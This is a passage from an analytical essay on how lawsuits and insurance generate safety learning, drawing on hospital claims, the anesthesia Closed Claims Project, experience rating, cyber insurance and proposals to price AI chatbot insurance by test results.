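Babcock is right about the verdicts, but an engineer would learn more from the complaints. All six plaintiffs in the example object to a tank near the rear, which is a good reason to run crash tests on that position, though it doesn't prove the position is dangerous. The hospitals in Schwartz's study likewise read the file and mostly ignore the result. Part of the disagreement between hospitals and manufacturers may come from looking at different parts of a lawsuit.

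Sontag (1994), in *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation*, describes how liability affected Unison Industries, a maker of aircraft ignition systems that had faced more than 35 major claims in 12 years. Lawyers once questioned one of its engineering managers for a day and a half about a product he had designed ten years earlier for a different employer. Companies in this position taught their staff how to write memos, checked the wording of documents before filing them, and limited which records they kept and for how long. Engineers had to be ready to explain why an improvement did not mean the old design was wrong. These precautions make it harder for a company to learn from its own records.

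But Sontag also reports that the big aircraft manufacturers tracked every accident, about five a day, and sent trained investigators to the serious ones in case somebody sued. Sontag counts this expensive work as a cost of liability, but it also gave the manufacturers a much better record of accidents than lawsuits alone could have. An AI developer that investigated every report of serious harm for fear of a lawsuit would benefit in the same way, as long as its lawyers let the engineers see the results.

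Sontag writes that supporters of product liability can point to "only a handful of cases" in which it made products safer. He gives no count, and he was arguing for legal changes that would have helped companies like his. Another chapter of the National Academy of Engineering book rejects the more extreme claims that lawsuits reduce research spending, so the industry authors may have exaggerated the damage.

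Tietz (1993), in *Strict Products Liability, Design Defects and Corporate Decision-Making*, disagrees more fundamentally with the industry accounts, arguing that manufacturers almost always know the risks of their designs and often choose the more dangerous design even when a safer one would cost little or nothing extra. If so, a vague signal is good enough, because the company already has the information and needs only a motive to act on it. This argument is plausible for a fuel tank, whose position somebody chose, but weaker for a chatbot, because nobody decided that it should tell people to double their blood thinners. The argument would apply again once the developer had found the 212 conversations and left the model unchanged.

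### How much weight these answers can bear

The low response rate is a serious problem for Schwartz's percentages, because people who find lawsuits useful may have been keener to answer a survey about them. If the 413 respondents were a random sample, the figure of 86% for reviewing complaints would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But only 8% of the association's members replied, so the respondents who review complaints make up just 7% of the membership. The true share could in principle be anywhere between 7% and 99%, depending on what the other 92% do. Hospitals with more than 400 beds were also overrepresented, making up 41% of the sample but less than 10% of American hospitals.

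About 71% of the respondents worked in risk management, so many of them were in effect judging their own work. Anonymity gave them less reason to boast, but they could still have overrated what they do. A review on the law website Jotwell points out that the study measured how useful respondents thought lawsuits were, not whether patients became safer. Some interviewees were unimpressed, including one who could not remember a lawsuit revealing anything new in 13 years.

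The specific examples are more convincing than the percentages. A risk manager might exaggerate how much a hospital learns from lawsuits, but is less likely to have invented the misread X-ray or the experts who refused to defend a colleague. The Boston study compared the contents of records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about lawsuits. Together, this evidence shows that some hospitals learn things from lawsuits that their own systems miss, but not how many hospitals do or how many injuries they prevent as a result.

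### Why patients' outcomes might not show the learning

Most studies in the 2020 JAMA review found no link between liability and safer care. One explanation is that risk managers are wrong and the changes they make after lawsuits don't help patients much. But there are at least two ways both sets of findings could be true.

Hospitals may have learned little from lawsuits during much of the period that the outcome studies cover. Frakes and Jena's records run from 1977 to 2005. According to Schwartz, hospitals kept information about lawsuits confidential for most of that time and began to share it with safety staff only in the 2000s.

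The benefit may also be too small for these studies to detect. Suppose a hospital where 400 patients die each year learns enough from its lawsuits to make one improvement annually, and each improvement then prevents one death a year. (These figures are invented and probably generous.) After five years, the improvements prevent five deaths a year. Now suppose the state had capped damages at the start, reducing claims by 29%, the estimate Frakes and Jena cite. If the hospital had learned 29% less, it would prevent about three and a half deaths a year instead of five, and its death rate would be about 0.4% higher. Frakes and Jena could not rule out an increase of 2.1%, more than five times as large.

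## What insurers' claim files taught anesthesiologists

In the 1980s, American anesthesiologists began pooling closed claims from insurers across the country to study accidents too rare for one hospital to learn from. Supporters of liability often cite what followed as proof that lawsuits can make a whole profession safer.

### Three percent of the doctors and 11% of the money

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999). Their share of claims was much smaller, at about 3.5% in the 1970s, according to *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989). A claim against them therefore cost roughly three times as much as the average malpractice claim. Anesthesia accidents can deprive patients of oxygen, which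 can cause death or permanent brain damage within a few minutes.

Richard Solazzi was training as an anesthesiologist in Seattle when a lawyer friend suggested that insurers' files contained a lot of information about anesthetic accidents, Ward (1986) recalls in *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data*. Solazzi and Ward went through ten years of one insurer's files in Washington State. Their results interested the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which began a national version of the study in 1984. Cheney directed it, and it became known as the Closed Claims Project.

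Insurers had already paid to collect the records, testimony and expert opinions in each file, because they needed them to settle or fight the claim. The project turned the files into data in four steps:

1. Practicing anesthesiologists volunteered to visit the insurers and fill in a standard form for each closed claim, following detailed instructions.
2. They recorded what had happened and also made judgments. Was the care adequate? Would a better examination before surgery have prevented the injury? Would a monitor have prevented it, even one that nobody could buy at the time?
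3. An anesthesiologist on the project's staff checked these judgments. If the first two disagreed, a second investigator looked at the claim, and if necessary three of them settled it together.
4. The project stored the claim without naming the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer, so that nobody could match it to the original file.

The judgments in the second step could have varied a lot between reviewers, so the project had 42 anesthesiologists assess 48 of the same claims. They agreed reasonably well, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's list, *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications* (1990). By 1999, the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organizations. Participating companies insured about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists.

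### Patterns that no single hospital could see

Among the first 900 claims, the project found 14 in which a young, healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia. Six patients died and eight suffered permanent brain damage, although the reviewers thought the staff had handled the emergency properly. The investigators suspected that chest compressions pump too little blood to the brain when spinal anesthesia has blocked the nerves that tighten the blood vessels. So they recommended giving epinephrine (adrenaline) early, and Cheney reports that later cases supported this advice.

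The pooled files suggested that customary practice needed to change. A court that judged these doctors by that practice would have found no negligence, and a single hospital would probably have blamed its one case on bad luck.

Another pattern was misplaced breathing tubes. In 29 of the first 432 claims, the tube had gone into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, and nobody noticed until the patient had died or suffered brain damage. In 18 of those 29 cases, the doctor had done the usual check, which was to listen to both sides of the chest. Caplan, Posner, Ward and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, found the same problem in a larger set of 1,541 claims, about a third of which involved breathing. In 48% of the misplaced-tube cases where the file showed that the doctor had listened to the chest, the doctor had wrongly concluded that the tube was in the right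 place.

When the check works, the doctor moves the tube, the patient is fine, and no claim follows. The files therefore leave out the successes and can't establish that the check fails half the time. But they did show that the check could fail even when competent doctors performed it, which was enough reason to look for a better one.

### Which accidents monitors could have prevented

Two devices looked promising. A *pulse oximeter* clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, and a *capnograph* measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. If the breathing tube is in the stomach, the capnograph detects hardly any carbon dioxide.

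Tinker, Dull, Caplan and colleagues (1989), in *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, asked reviewers which past accidents additional monitors could have prevented. They had 1,175 claims from 17 insurers, and enough information to judge 1,097 of them. The reviewers thought that monitors could have prevented about 346 of the injuries (31.5%), and that a pulse oximeter and a capnometer together could have prevented 93% of those. At least half of the preventable injuries were deaths, and these preventable claims cost 11 times as much as the rest. Ward had reported something similar from an early batch of 156 claims, in which monitors would have prevented 20% of the complications, and those complications accounted for $13 million of the $24 million in payments.

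From these numbers, insurers and doctors could identify a specific change and estimate what it might save, which they could not do from a high premium alone. The estimates were uncertain because the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which made it easy to imagine an alarm saving the patient. In practice, people sometimes ignore alarms. Ranum's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* describes a later case in which staff blamed a low oximeter reading on faulty equipment when the patient's breathing tubes had come apart.

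### Standards and cheaper insurance

Anesthesiologists began setting monitoring standards before the 1989 analysis. Harvard's hospitals insured themselves, and their insurer asked whether major anesthesia accidents were preventable. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) describes how a committee then reviewed past claims and incidents and wrote compulsory monitoring rules. The national society adopted its own standards in 1986, when the Closed Claims Project had produced only preliminary results. Cheney says the society's committee considered the project's findings when it wrote the requirements for oximeters and carbon dioxide measurement. He doesn't claim the standards depended on those findings, but says no other substantial national evidence existed at the time.

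Insurers then began paying doctors to comply. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, lists what insurers in several states offered.

| State | Discount on premium | What the anesthesiologist had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 20% | Use both devices and record their use |
| Massachusetts | 15–20% | Follow the society's standards and use both devices where appropriate |
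| Texas | 6% in 1987, later 25% | Follow the society's standards |
| Kansas | 25% | Follow the society's standards |
| Louisiana | 20% | Use pulse oximeters, which the insurer now required |
| Colorado | None | Nothing (the insurer issued voluntary guidelines) |

These discounts rewarded a particular precaution. An anesthesiologist in Alabama could earn one without a long claim-free record, and the insurer could check for the devices. But claims also fell in Colorado, where there was no discount, so the guidelines or the doctors' own worries may have been enough to reduce them.

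Pierce reports that the main state-backed insurer in Massachusetts had 27 major claims for lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. I would not put much weight on the exact size of this fall, because Turpin gives the same insurer's earlier average as only six to eight such claims a year. The timing is also odd. The discount scheme began in July 1987, and malpractice claims usually arrive almost two years after the injury, so many claims made in 1988 should have concerned operations from before the scheme. Perhaps insurers hear about deaths and brain damage much sooner than about other injuries, or perhaps doctors had already started using the monitors.

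### Whether lawsuits made anesthesia safer

Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, make the most forceful case that anesthesiologists learned from insurers' claim files. They cite estimates that anesthesia deaths fell from between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 operations to 1 in 200,000 in about a decade. Anesthesiologists had known for years that many of these deaths were preventable, but acted only when their premiums reached two to three times the average for all doctors. In Hyman and Silver's account, errors lead to lawsuits, which raise premiums until fixing the problem is cheaper than continuing to pay. Premiums then fall because fewer patients are injured.

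Anesthesiologists faced outside pressure from publicity as well as lawsuits. In April 1982, the television program *20/20* reported that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia that year. Ellison Pierce, who was about to lead the national society, set up a patient safety committee in response, and in *Looking Back* (2007) he called the program a watershed. Hyman and Silver report that Pierce gave both malpractice claims and bad publicity as reasons for the campaign. Polinsky and Shavell would probably say the publicity might have been enough on its own. But the claim files could show anesthesiologists that listening to the chest was unreliable, something a television program could not have shown them.

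It is harder to show that the monitors caused the improvement. In 2006, Cheney and colleagues analyzed 6,894 claims and found that the share involving death or brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000. Oximeters and capnographs only came into common use in the middle of this period, and the researchers found no link between the spread of these monitors and the decline. Training, drugs and equipment were also improving, and any of these could have contributed.

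In *To See or Not to See*, an editorial on the study, Lagasse (2006) argued that closed claims could never have answered the question. The project had no count of the anesthetics doctors had given, so its researchers could calculate only the share of claims involving death or brain damage. That share can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose an insurer had 56 such claims out of 100 in the 1970s and 56 out of 180 in the 1990s. The share would drop from 56% to 31%, the same drop Cheney had reported in 1999, even though just as many people had died or suffered brain damage.

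Something like this may have happened to some extent. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) found that outpatient surgery grew from almost none of the claims in the 1970s to a quarter in the 1990s, and most of those claims involved temporary injuries. Lagasse adds that the insurers supplying files changed over the years, as did lawyers' choice of cases. An insurer covering both a hospital and its doctors might also settle on the hospital's behalf and have the doctors dropped from the claim. In an earlier study Lagasse worked on, none of the 13 patients injured by an anesthesia error made a claim, while reviewers found no error in 18 cases that did lead to legal action.

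The types of accident provide better evidence that the monitors helped. Cheney's 1999 article reports that claims for death and brain damage fell for misplaced tubes and inadequate breathing, which the monitors detect. They stayed roughly constant for difficult intubations, where the tube is hard to insert and a monitor is less useful. A general improvement in training should have reduced all three. The comparison still uses shares of claims, so it isn't decisive, but the pattern is hard to explain if the monitors did nothing.

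Researchers who did have a count of patients faced a different problem, because these accidents are very rare. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review by Islam and Auerbach, describes 11 major accidents in more than a million anesthetics at Harvard's hospitals from 1976 to 1988. Only one happened after the new rules of mid-1985. The expected number would have been about three if nothing had changed, so the difference could easily be chance. A randomized trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients found no effect on deaths or complications, although staff with oximeters noticed more episodes of low oxygen. If 1 anesthetic in 10,000 kills the patient, each group in that trial would have had about one such death, too few to show whether oximeters prevent half of these deaths.

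The claim files were useful for deciding what to change but poor for measuring how much the changes helped, as Cheney himself said. A register of children's cardiac arrests, which the project helped set up in 1994, partly fixed this by also counting anesthetics, so that a rate could be calculated. Its 63 hospitals reported nearly 300 arrests in more than a million anesthetics, or about 2.7 per 10,000.

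Progress may also have stopped. Ranum compared one large insurer's claims from 2007–2012 with those from 2013–2018 and found mostly the same injuries in the same proportions. Deaths made up 23% of claims in both periods, and claims per anesthesiologist barely fell. Perhaps the files had already revealed the problems that a simple device could solve.

### What AI claims would need

Anesthesiologists could learn from these files because they pooled claims across insurers, described each accident on the same form, had experts read the files, and found a fix that others could check. AI claims currently meet few of these conditions.

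Insurers have barely started pooling their AI claims data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers lack data on the frequency and size of AI losses. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had had an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. An uninsured loss leaves no insurer's file to study. The files that do exist are probably scattered across cyber, professional and product liability policies. Risk & Insurance's *From Data Silos to Shared Insights* urges insurers and AI companies to share data, which suggests that they mostly don't.

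A large chatbot developer needs pooled records less than a hospital did, because its own logs cover millions of users. The companies that build on its models need them more. A travel agency might see one serious failure in five years, and only someone with the files of 500 agencies would notice that the same model caused all their failures. These companies are almost absent from the available data. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear.

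AI claims also seem to lack a common form. Medical insurers still use one, and *Analysis of Closed Claims in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes a coding system with 22 areas that an insurer applied to every closed claim. Counts of AI lawsuits usually sort them by legal category. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, of which 11.9% were about patents and 11.2% about copyright. "Personal injury" in that count means mainly privacy violations and misuse of data. An engineer can do little with these labels. For Martin's case, a useful form would record the model version, the question, the advice to double the dose, and whether a filter on dosing questions would have stopped it.

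Expert review would be easy to organize if the experts could get access to AI developers' files. Doctors owned most of the insurance companies that first opened their files to the anesthesiologists, so the people deciding on access also stood to pay lower premiums. AI developers, by contrast, compete with each other, and their lawyers would worry about the files being used in later lawsuits. Anonymity helped the anesthesiologists with the legal concern, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Exploratory Data Analysis Request Form* still prohibits using the data in litigation. But there are so few leading AI models that removing the developer's name from a transcript might not hide whose model produced it.

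Some AI faults do have a *checkable fix*. An insurer could ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about missed doses and give a discount if it never recommended taking a double dose, much as the Alabama insurer rewarded the use of oximeters. Such a test would be much harder to design for the chest pain advice, where no single answer is clearly wrong.

It also helped anesthesiologists that their field changed slowly. An injury took about five years to reach the database, but a tube in the esophagus was as dangerous in 1989 as it had been in 1984, and the same device detected it. An AI developer would release about four new models in that time. An AI version of the project would therefore have to concentrate on faults that persist from one model to the next, and somebody would need to rerun old cases on new models to identify them.

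## Whether insurance premiums reward specific safety measures

An anesthesiologist in Alabama could get a 20% discount on insurance premiums by using two specific monitors. Premiums don't always reward a precaution this directly. An AI developer that fixes its chatbot's dosing advice will pay less only if its insurer can detect the improvement, either in the claims against the developer or by examining the chatbot.

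### How an insurer sets a premium

Suppose a company with $100 million in annual revenue runs a customer service chatbot and wants liability insurance. An *underwriter*, the person at the insurer who decides whether to accept a customer and at what price, first puts the company in a *risk class* of similar businesses. If claims in that class cost the insurer an average of $1 for every $1,000 of revenue, the starting price is $100,000. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the insurer's expenses and profit.)

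The underwriter can then adjust the price or the terms:

- *Past claims.* Setting a customer's premium by its own past claims is called *experience rating*.
- *Questionnaires and inspections.* The insurer asks about precautions, or sends someone to check them, and may give a discount.
- *Deductible.* The company pays the first part of each claim itself, as Martin's developer paid the first $250,000. A higher deductible lowers the premium.
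- *Exclusions.* The policy leaves out certain kinds of loss, and the company bears those alone.

Deductibles and exclusions limit *moral hazard*, the weaker incentive to take care when an insurer bears the loss. But insurers can lower a developer's premium for fixing a safety problem only if they use experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, or inspections.

### Why a fix barely moves a small firm's premium

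An insurer that looks at a short claims record can't tell whether the customer is careful or lucky. Actuaries, the statisticians who work out insurance prices, therefore take a weighted average:

expected claims = *Z* × (the customer's own average) + (1 − *Z*) × (the class average)

The weight *Z* is called the *credibility* of the customer's record, and the usual formula for it is

*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

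Here *n* is the number of years of claims experience, and *k* is the random variation in one customer's yearly claims divided by the variation in true claim rates between customers. If claims are mostly random, *k* is large and the insurer gives the customer's record little weight.

Suppose companies in the chatbot class average one claim every five years, or 0.2 a year, and each claim costs the insurer $500,000. Their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1. In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly count equals its average, so the random variation is 0.2. The variation between companies is 0.1², or 0.01, so *k* is 0.2/0.01, or 20 years. With five years of records, *Z* is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%.

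Now the company makes a change that halves its claims. A year later, only one of the five years in its claims average reflects the change, so the average has fallen by about 10%. The insurer gives that average a weight of 20%, so the premium falls by 2%, or $2,000. After five years the premium has fallen by 10%, or $10,000, while the insurer has been saving an average of $50,000 a year.

Companies with more claims do better, as the table shows for three classes in which the standard deviation is always half the average.

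| Average claims a year | *k* | Credibility of five years' records | Premium cut one year after halving claims | Cut after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 years | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 years | 71% | 7% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.2 years | 96% | 10% | 48% |

These cuts are averages, and for a company in the top row, luck affects the premium more than the fix does. A company with the average claim rate has a 37% chance of going five years without a claim, which would earn it a 20% discount even if it fixed nothing. Raising *Z* would not help, because the insurer would then reward luck even more. The table also assumes that claims arrive at once. If they take two years to arrive, as malpractice claims do, the first discount also takes two years.

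The deductible gives this company a stronger incentive than the premium does. Suppose the average claim costs $750,000, of which the company pays $250,000. Halving its claims saves the company and its insurer a combined $75,000 a year. The company gets $25,000 of that through the deductible, plus a premium cut that starts at $2,000 and reaches $10,000 after five years. If the fix costs $40,000 a year, it saves much more than it costs overall, but the company loses money on it.

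Experience rating works much better for a large developer with many claims, but it still sets one premium for all of the developer's behaviors. A developer whose premium falls by 10% can't tell from that alone whether its dosing advice improved or its other answers did.

### Car insurance that monitors driving

Car insurers face the same problem, because most drivers crash too rarely for insurers to learn much from their records. Some now offer a discount to customers who let a device or phone app record how they drive. The insurer can then learn about a driver within weeks, because someone who may crash once in a decade still brakes every day.

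The best evidence that discounts for safe driving change behavior comes from *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021), a study of a large American insurer. New customers could agree to short-term tracking in exchange for a possible discount at renewal. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, so simply comparing them with other customers would have exaggerated the effect. Jin and Vasserman instead examined how the monitored drivers' claims changed after tracking ended, using unmonitored drivers as a comparison group. They estimated that drivers were 30% safer while monitored.

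That is a large effect for a discount, and it shows up in claims as well as in the behavior that the device records. But drivers became less careful when the tracking stopped, which suggests that an insurer would have to keep testing a chatbot after giving its developer a discount. Many drivers also declined to take part, even though they could have saved money.

In a study of another American insurer, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu found that monitored drivers braked hard 21% less often after six months but did not drive fewer miles. They got regular feedback on their braking, so they knew how to change their driving and how much they might save.

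Hard braking can warn of crashes, much as bad answers about drug doses in a developer's logs can warn of harm. Car insurers can base premiums on hard braking because they have data on enough drivers to know how it relates to crashes. AI insurers could count bad answers just as easily, but they have few claims to compare the counts with.

Insurers have also based prices on inspections. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a schedule that scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to fight fires, using standards for equipment, training and water supply. Property owners in communities with better scores pay less. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. A fire chief or a plant manager can read these assessments and see what would improve the result. In both industries, though, engineers had a good idea of which precautions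 work.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the most discouraging precedent. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to grow the market. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the hope was that insurers would use their claims data to find out which security measures worked and give discounts for them. Insurers could update their terms every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

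Schwarcz and Wolff argue that almost none of this happened, and that most insurers set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. To judge a customer's security, they relied on long questionnaires, which miss important details. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Better checks existed, but brokers and customers wanted a quick application, and an insurer that insisted on a technical inspection risked losing business to one that didn't.

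Cyber insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. A company could tell from its higher premium that ransomware had become expensive, but not which of its own weaknesses to fix.

Insurers also learned less from their own files than the anesthesiologists had. Their records often don't show which safeguards a hacked company had in place, partly because the lawyers are reluctant to record findings. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, which made it harder for the insured company to find out what had gone wrong.

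Cyber insurers now often give discounts of up to 25% for good security, including multi-factor authentication and reliable backups, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Many insurers have also started scanning customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year. So premiums do reward some measures, at least those an insurer can confirm with a scan or a simple question.

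It is less clear that these measures reduced harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the most successful quarter of large cyber insurers paid out, on average, a 29% smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole, and that the gap between the best and worst insurers widened during the ransomware surge. But some insurers will always do better by chance, and the differences grow when claims are high. An insurer can also lower this share by raising prices or turning away careless customers, which doesn't make anyone more secure. A German survey gives somewhat better evidence. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. But the businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

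Multi-factor authentication seems to have spread largely because insurers began requiring it. A requirement can work where a discount doesn't, since a company that can't get insurance may lose contracts or loans. But requiring one well-known security measure takes less judgment than deciding which of a chatbot's many behaviors deserves a discount.

### Trout's case for insurers as private regulators

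Trout has written the most developed reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance startup, and so has an interest in the answer. Trout reports finishing the research before joining the company, which did not fund it.

Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can make companies less careful (moral hazard), but that insurers also inspect customers, set conditions and pay for safety research. Insurers reduce harm on balance if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. They have more room to do so when companies were taking too little care to begin with.

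Trout argues that this is true of leading AI developers. They are racing for market share and couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Each also prefers to let its competitors fund safety research, and young companies run by optimistic founders tend to neglect rare dangers. An insurer would have its own money at stake and would not be in the race. Whether it actually reduced harm would then depend on four things:

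- *The customer.* If a developer knows far more about its product than the insurer does, the insurer will find it hard to tell good precautions from bad ones.
- *The risk.* Past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes quickly. With liability risks, an insurer may also find that good lawyers save it more money than safety work does.
- *The insurer.* Some large companies insure themselves through a subsidiary, known as a *pure captive*, which is not independent enough to restrain its parent.
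- *The market.* Insurers that compete for customers may charge too little and ask too few questions.

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the insurance market won't reward specific safety measures well without help from policymakers, but they disagree about whether the market is worth fixing. Schwarcz and Wolff think only rules set in advance can change how developers protect their systems. Trout replies that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor, and that even crude pricing has some value because premiums that rise with the scale of a company's business discourage reckless expansion. That is a reasonable defense of crude pricing as a cost signal, but a developer can't learn which behavior to change from a premium that depends on scale.

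Trout's own framework also implies that insurers have much less potential to reduce harm in cases like Martin's, because customers and liability already push companies to prevent small risks and product accidents. Insurers could do most about catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product.

For such catastrophes, Trout proposes a *mutual*, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. The leading AI developers would insure each other and pay premiums based on their risks. Lawmakers would require them to carry catastrophe insurance and would not accept a pure captive, an insurer that a single developer owns to cover itself. Because nearly the whole industry would belong to the mutual, it would gain from safety research that no single developer wants to fund, and it wouldn't have to relax its checks to compete with other insurers.

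The model is nuclear power, where operators own a mutual insurer that gives them discounts for passing inspections by other operators. Trout also notes that nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. Insurers with little data can therefore sometimes estimate the risk of a rare disaster better than officials can.

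A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have perhaps five members and no past catastrophes, so it would have almost no claims history and would have to base premiums on inspections. An inspector could name the specific behavior that raised a developer's premium. But inspectors would need access to unreleased models, and the mutual's owners would be fierce competitors with many secrets to keep from each other. The members would also have to agree on which behaviors are dangerous, which is harder than agreeing on how to maintain equipment such as a cooling pump.

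### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

For several years, most insurance for AI came from ordinary business policies that covered its mistakes by default because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement known as "silent AI". Over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still of this kind in March 2026, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The insurers hadn't asked about the risk or charged for it, so a customer could improve or neglect its chatbot without changing its premium.

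Insurers are now removing this cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that in January 2026, the organization that drafts standard American policies introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers haven't checked theirs. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market without a clear standard.

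When an insurance policy excludes mistakes made by a company's chatbot, the company bears their full cost. This avoids moral hazard and gives a solvent company more reason to prevent the mistakes, but the company also loses an insurer that might have inspected the chatbot. The exclusion applies equally to a tested system and one deployed recklessly, so it gives the company little guidance about which safety measures to adopt.

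Companies can buy AI cover separately. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists policies from the reinsurer Munich Re and startups including Armilla and Corgi. Maximum payouts range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. S&P Global reports that another startup, Testudo, recently launched a policy for generative AI, and that its chief executive calls this market a "fairly unique niche".

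For the leading developers, $50 million is very little. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion and that its insurance didn't pay for all of it. Anthropic's IPO filing also warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong* reports that insurers are more cautious about AI developers than about the businesses that use their models.

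Premiums therefore give little guidance to the companies that train the most capable models. These companies would pay most of the cost of a large lawsuit themselves, and insurers would have little influence over how they train or test their models.

### What AI insurers check

Insurers have more influence over the thousands of companies that build products on those models, if they can find out what these companies are doing. CSIS considers it the market's most basic problem that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. The usual cybersecurity questions may not help much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, though her company sells risk evidence to underwriters and benefits if the usual questions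 are useless.

An insurer can ask for a certificate instead of inspecting each product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout, compares four sets of rules. They differ most in how they treat hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

| Standard | What it asks for on hallucinations | Is there a test to pass? | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
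| ISO 42001 | Nothing specific; companies define and document their own checks | No | Probably every five years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended ways to measure and reduce them | No (it is voluntary guidance) | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | A general check for invalid outputs | No | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Particular safeguards, such as filters and citations | Yes, every quarter | Every quarter |

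Only under AIUC-1 would a company reliably learn that its chatbot gives too many false answers. Trout's employer owns that standard, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses, but the difference in approach is real. A company with excellent paperwork could earn an ISO 42001 certificate even if its chatbot told people to double their dose of blood thinners.

The paper also recommends auditing customers in two rounds, with time in between to fix the faults found in the first. A company would then get a list of faults before anyone was hurt, and it would face a higher premium or lose its cover if it ignored them. It would learn much more about what to fix this way than from a premium alone.

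### Pricing a chatbot by its test results

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* goes further and proposes using test results to set the premium. Its formula is

premium = (severity × probability × usage × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is the chance of one per unit of use. Two other factors adjust for the system's design and the industry it is used in. The accumulation factor adds a charge for the risk that one fault will affect many customers at once. Testers would estimate the probability by running the chatbot through realistic conversations, so the insurer wouldn't have to wait for claims.

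In the earlier example, a company that halved its claims saved 2% of its premium after a year. Suppose its chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year and testers find a harmful answer in 4 out of every 10,000. The chatbot would then give 40 harmful answers a year. If one in 200 leads to a claim costing the insurer $500,000, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. After the fix, the testers find harmful answers in only 2 out of every 10,000 conversations. If the other factors stay the same, the premium falls by half at the next renewal. A computer could quickly run the roughly 45,000 conversations the testers would need to detect this improvement as reliably as the developer that counted claims for nine years.

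The weak point is estimating how many harmful answers lead to claims. An insurer with few past claims has to guess a rate, such as one in 200, and the true rate is surely different for drug doses and hotel bookings. A company could also train its chatbot to do well on the insurer's test without making it safer for customers. Car insurers can check their scores against crashes, and AI insurers would need a similar check before they could trust their own scores.

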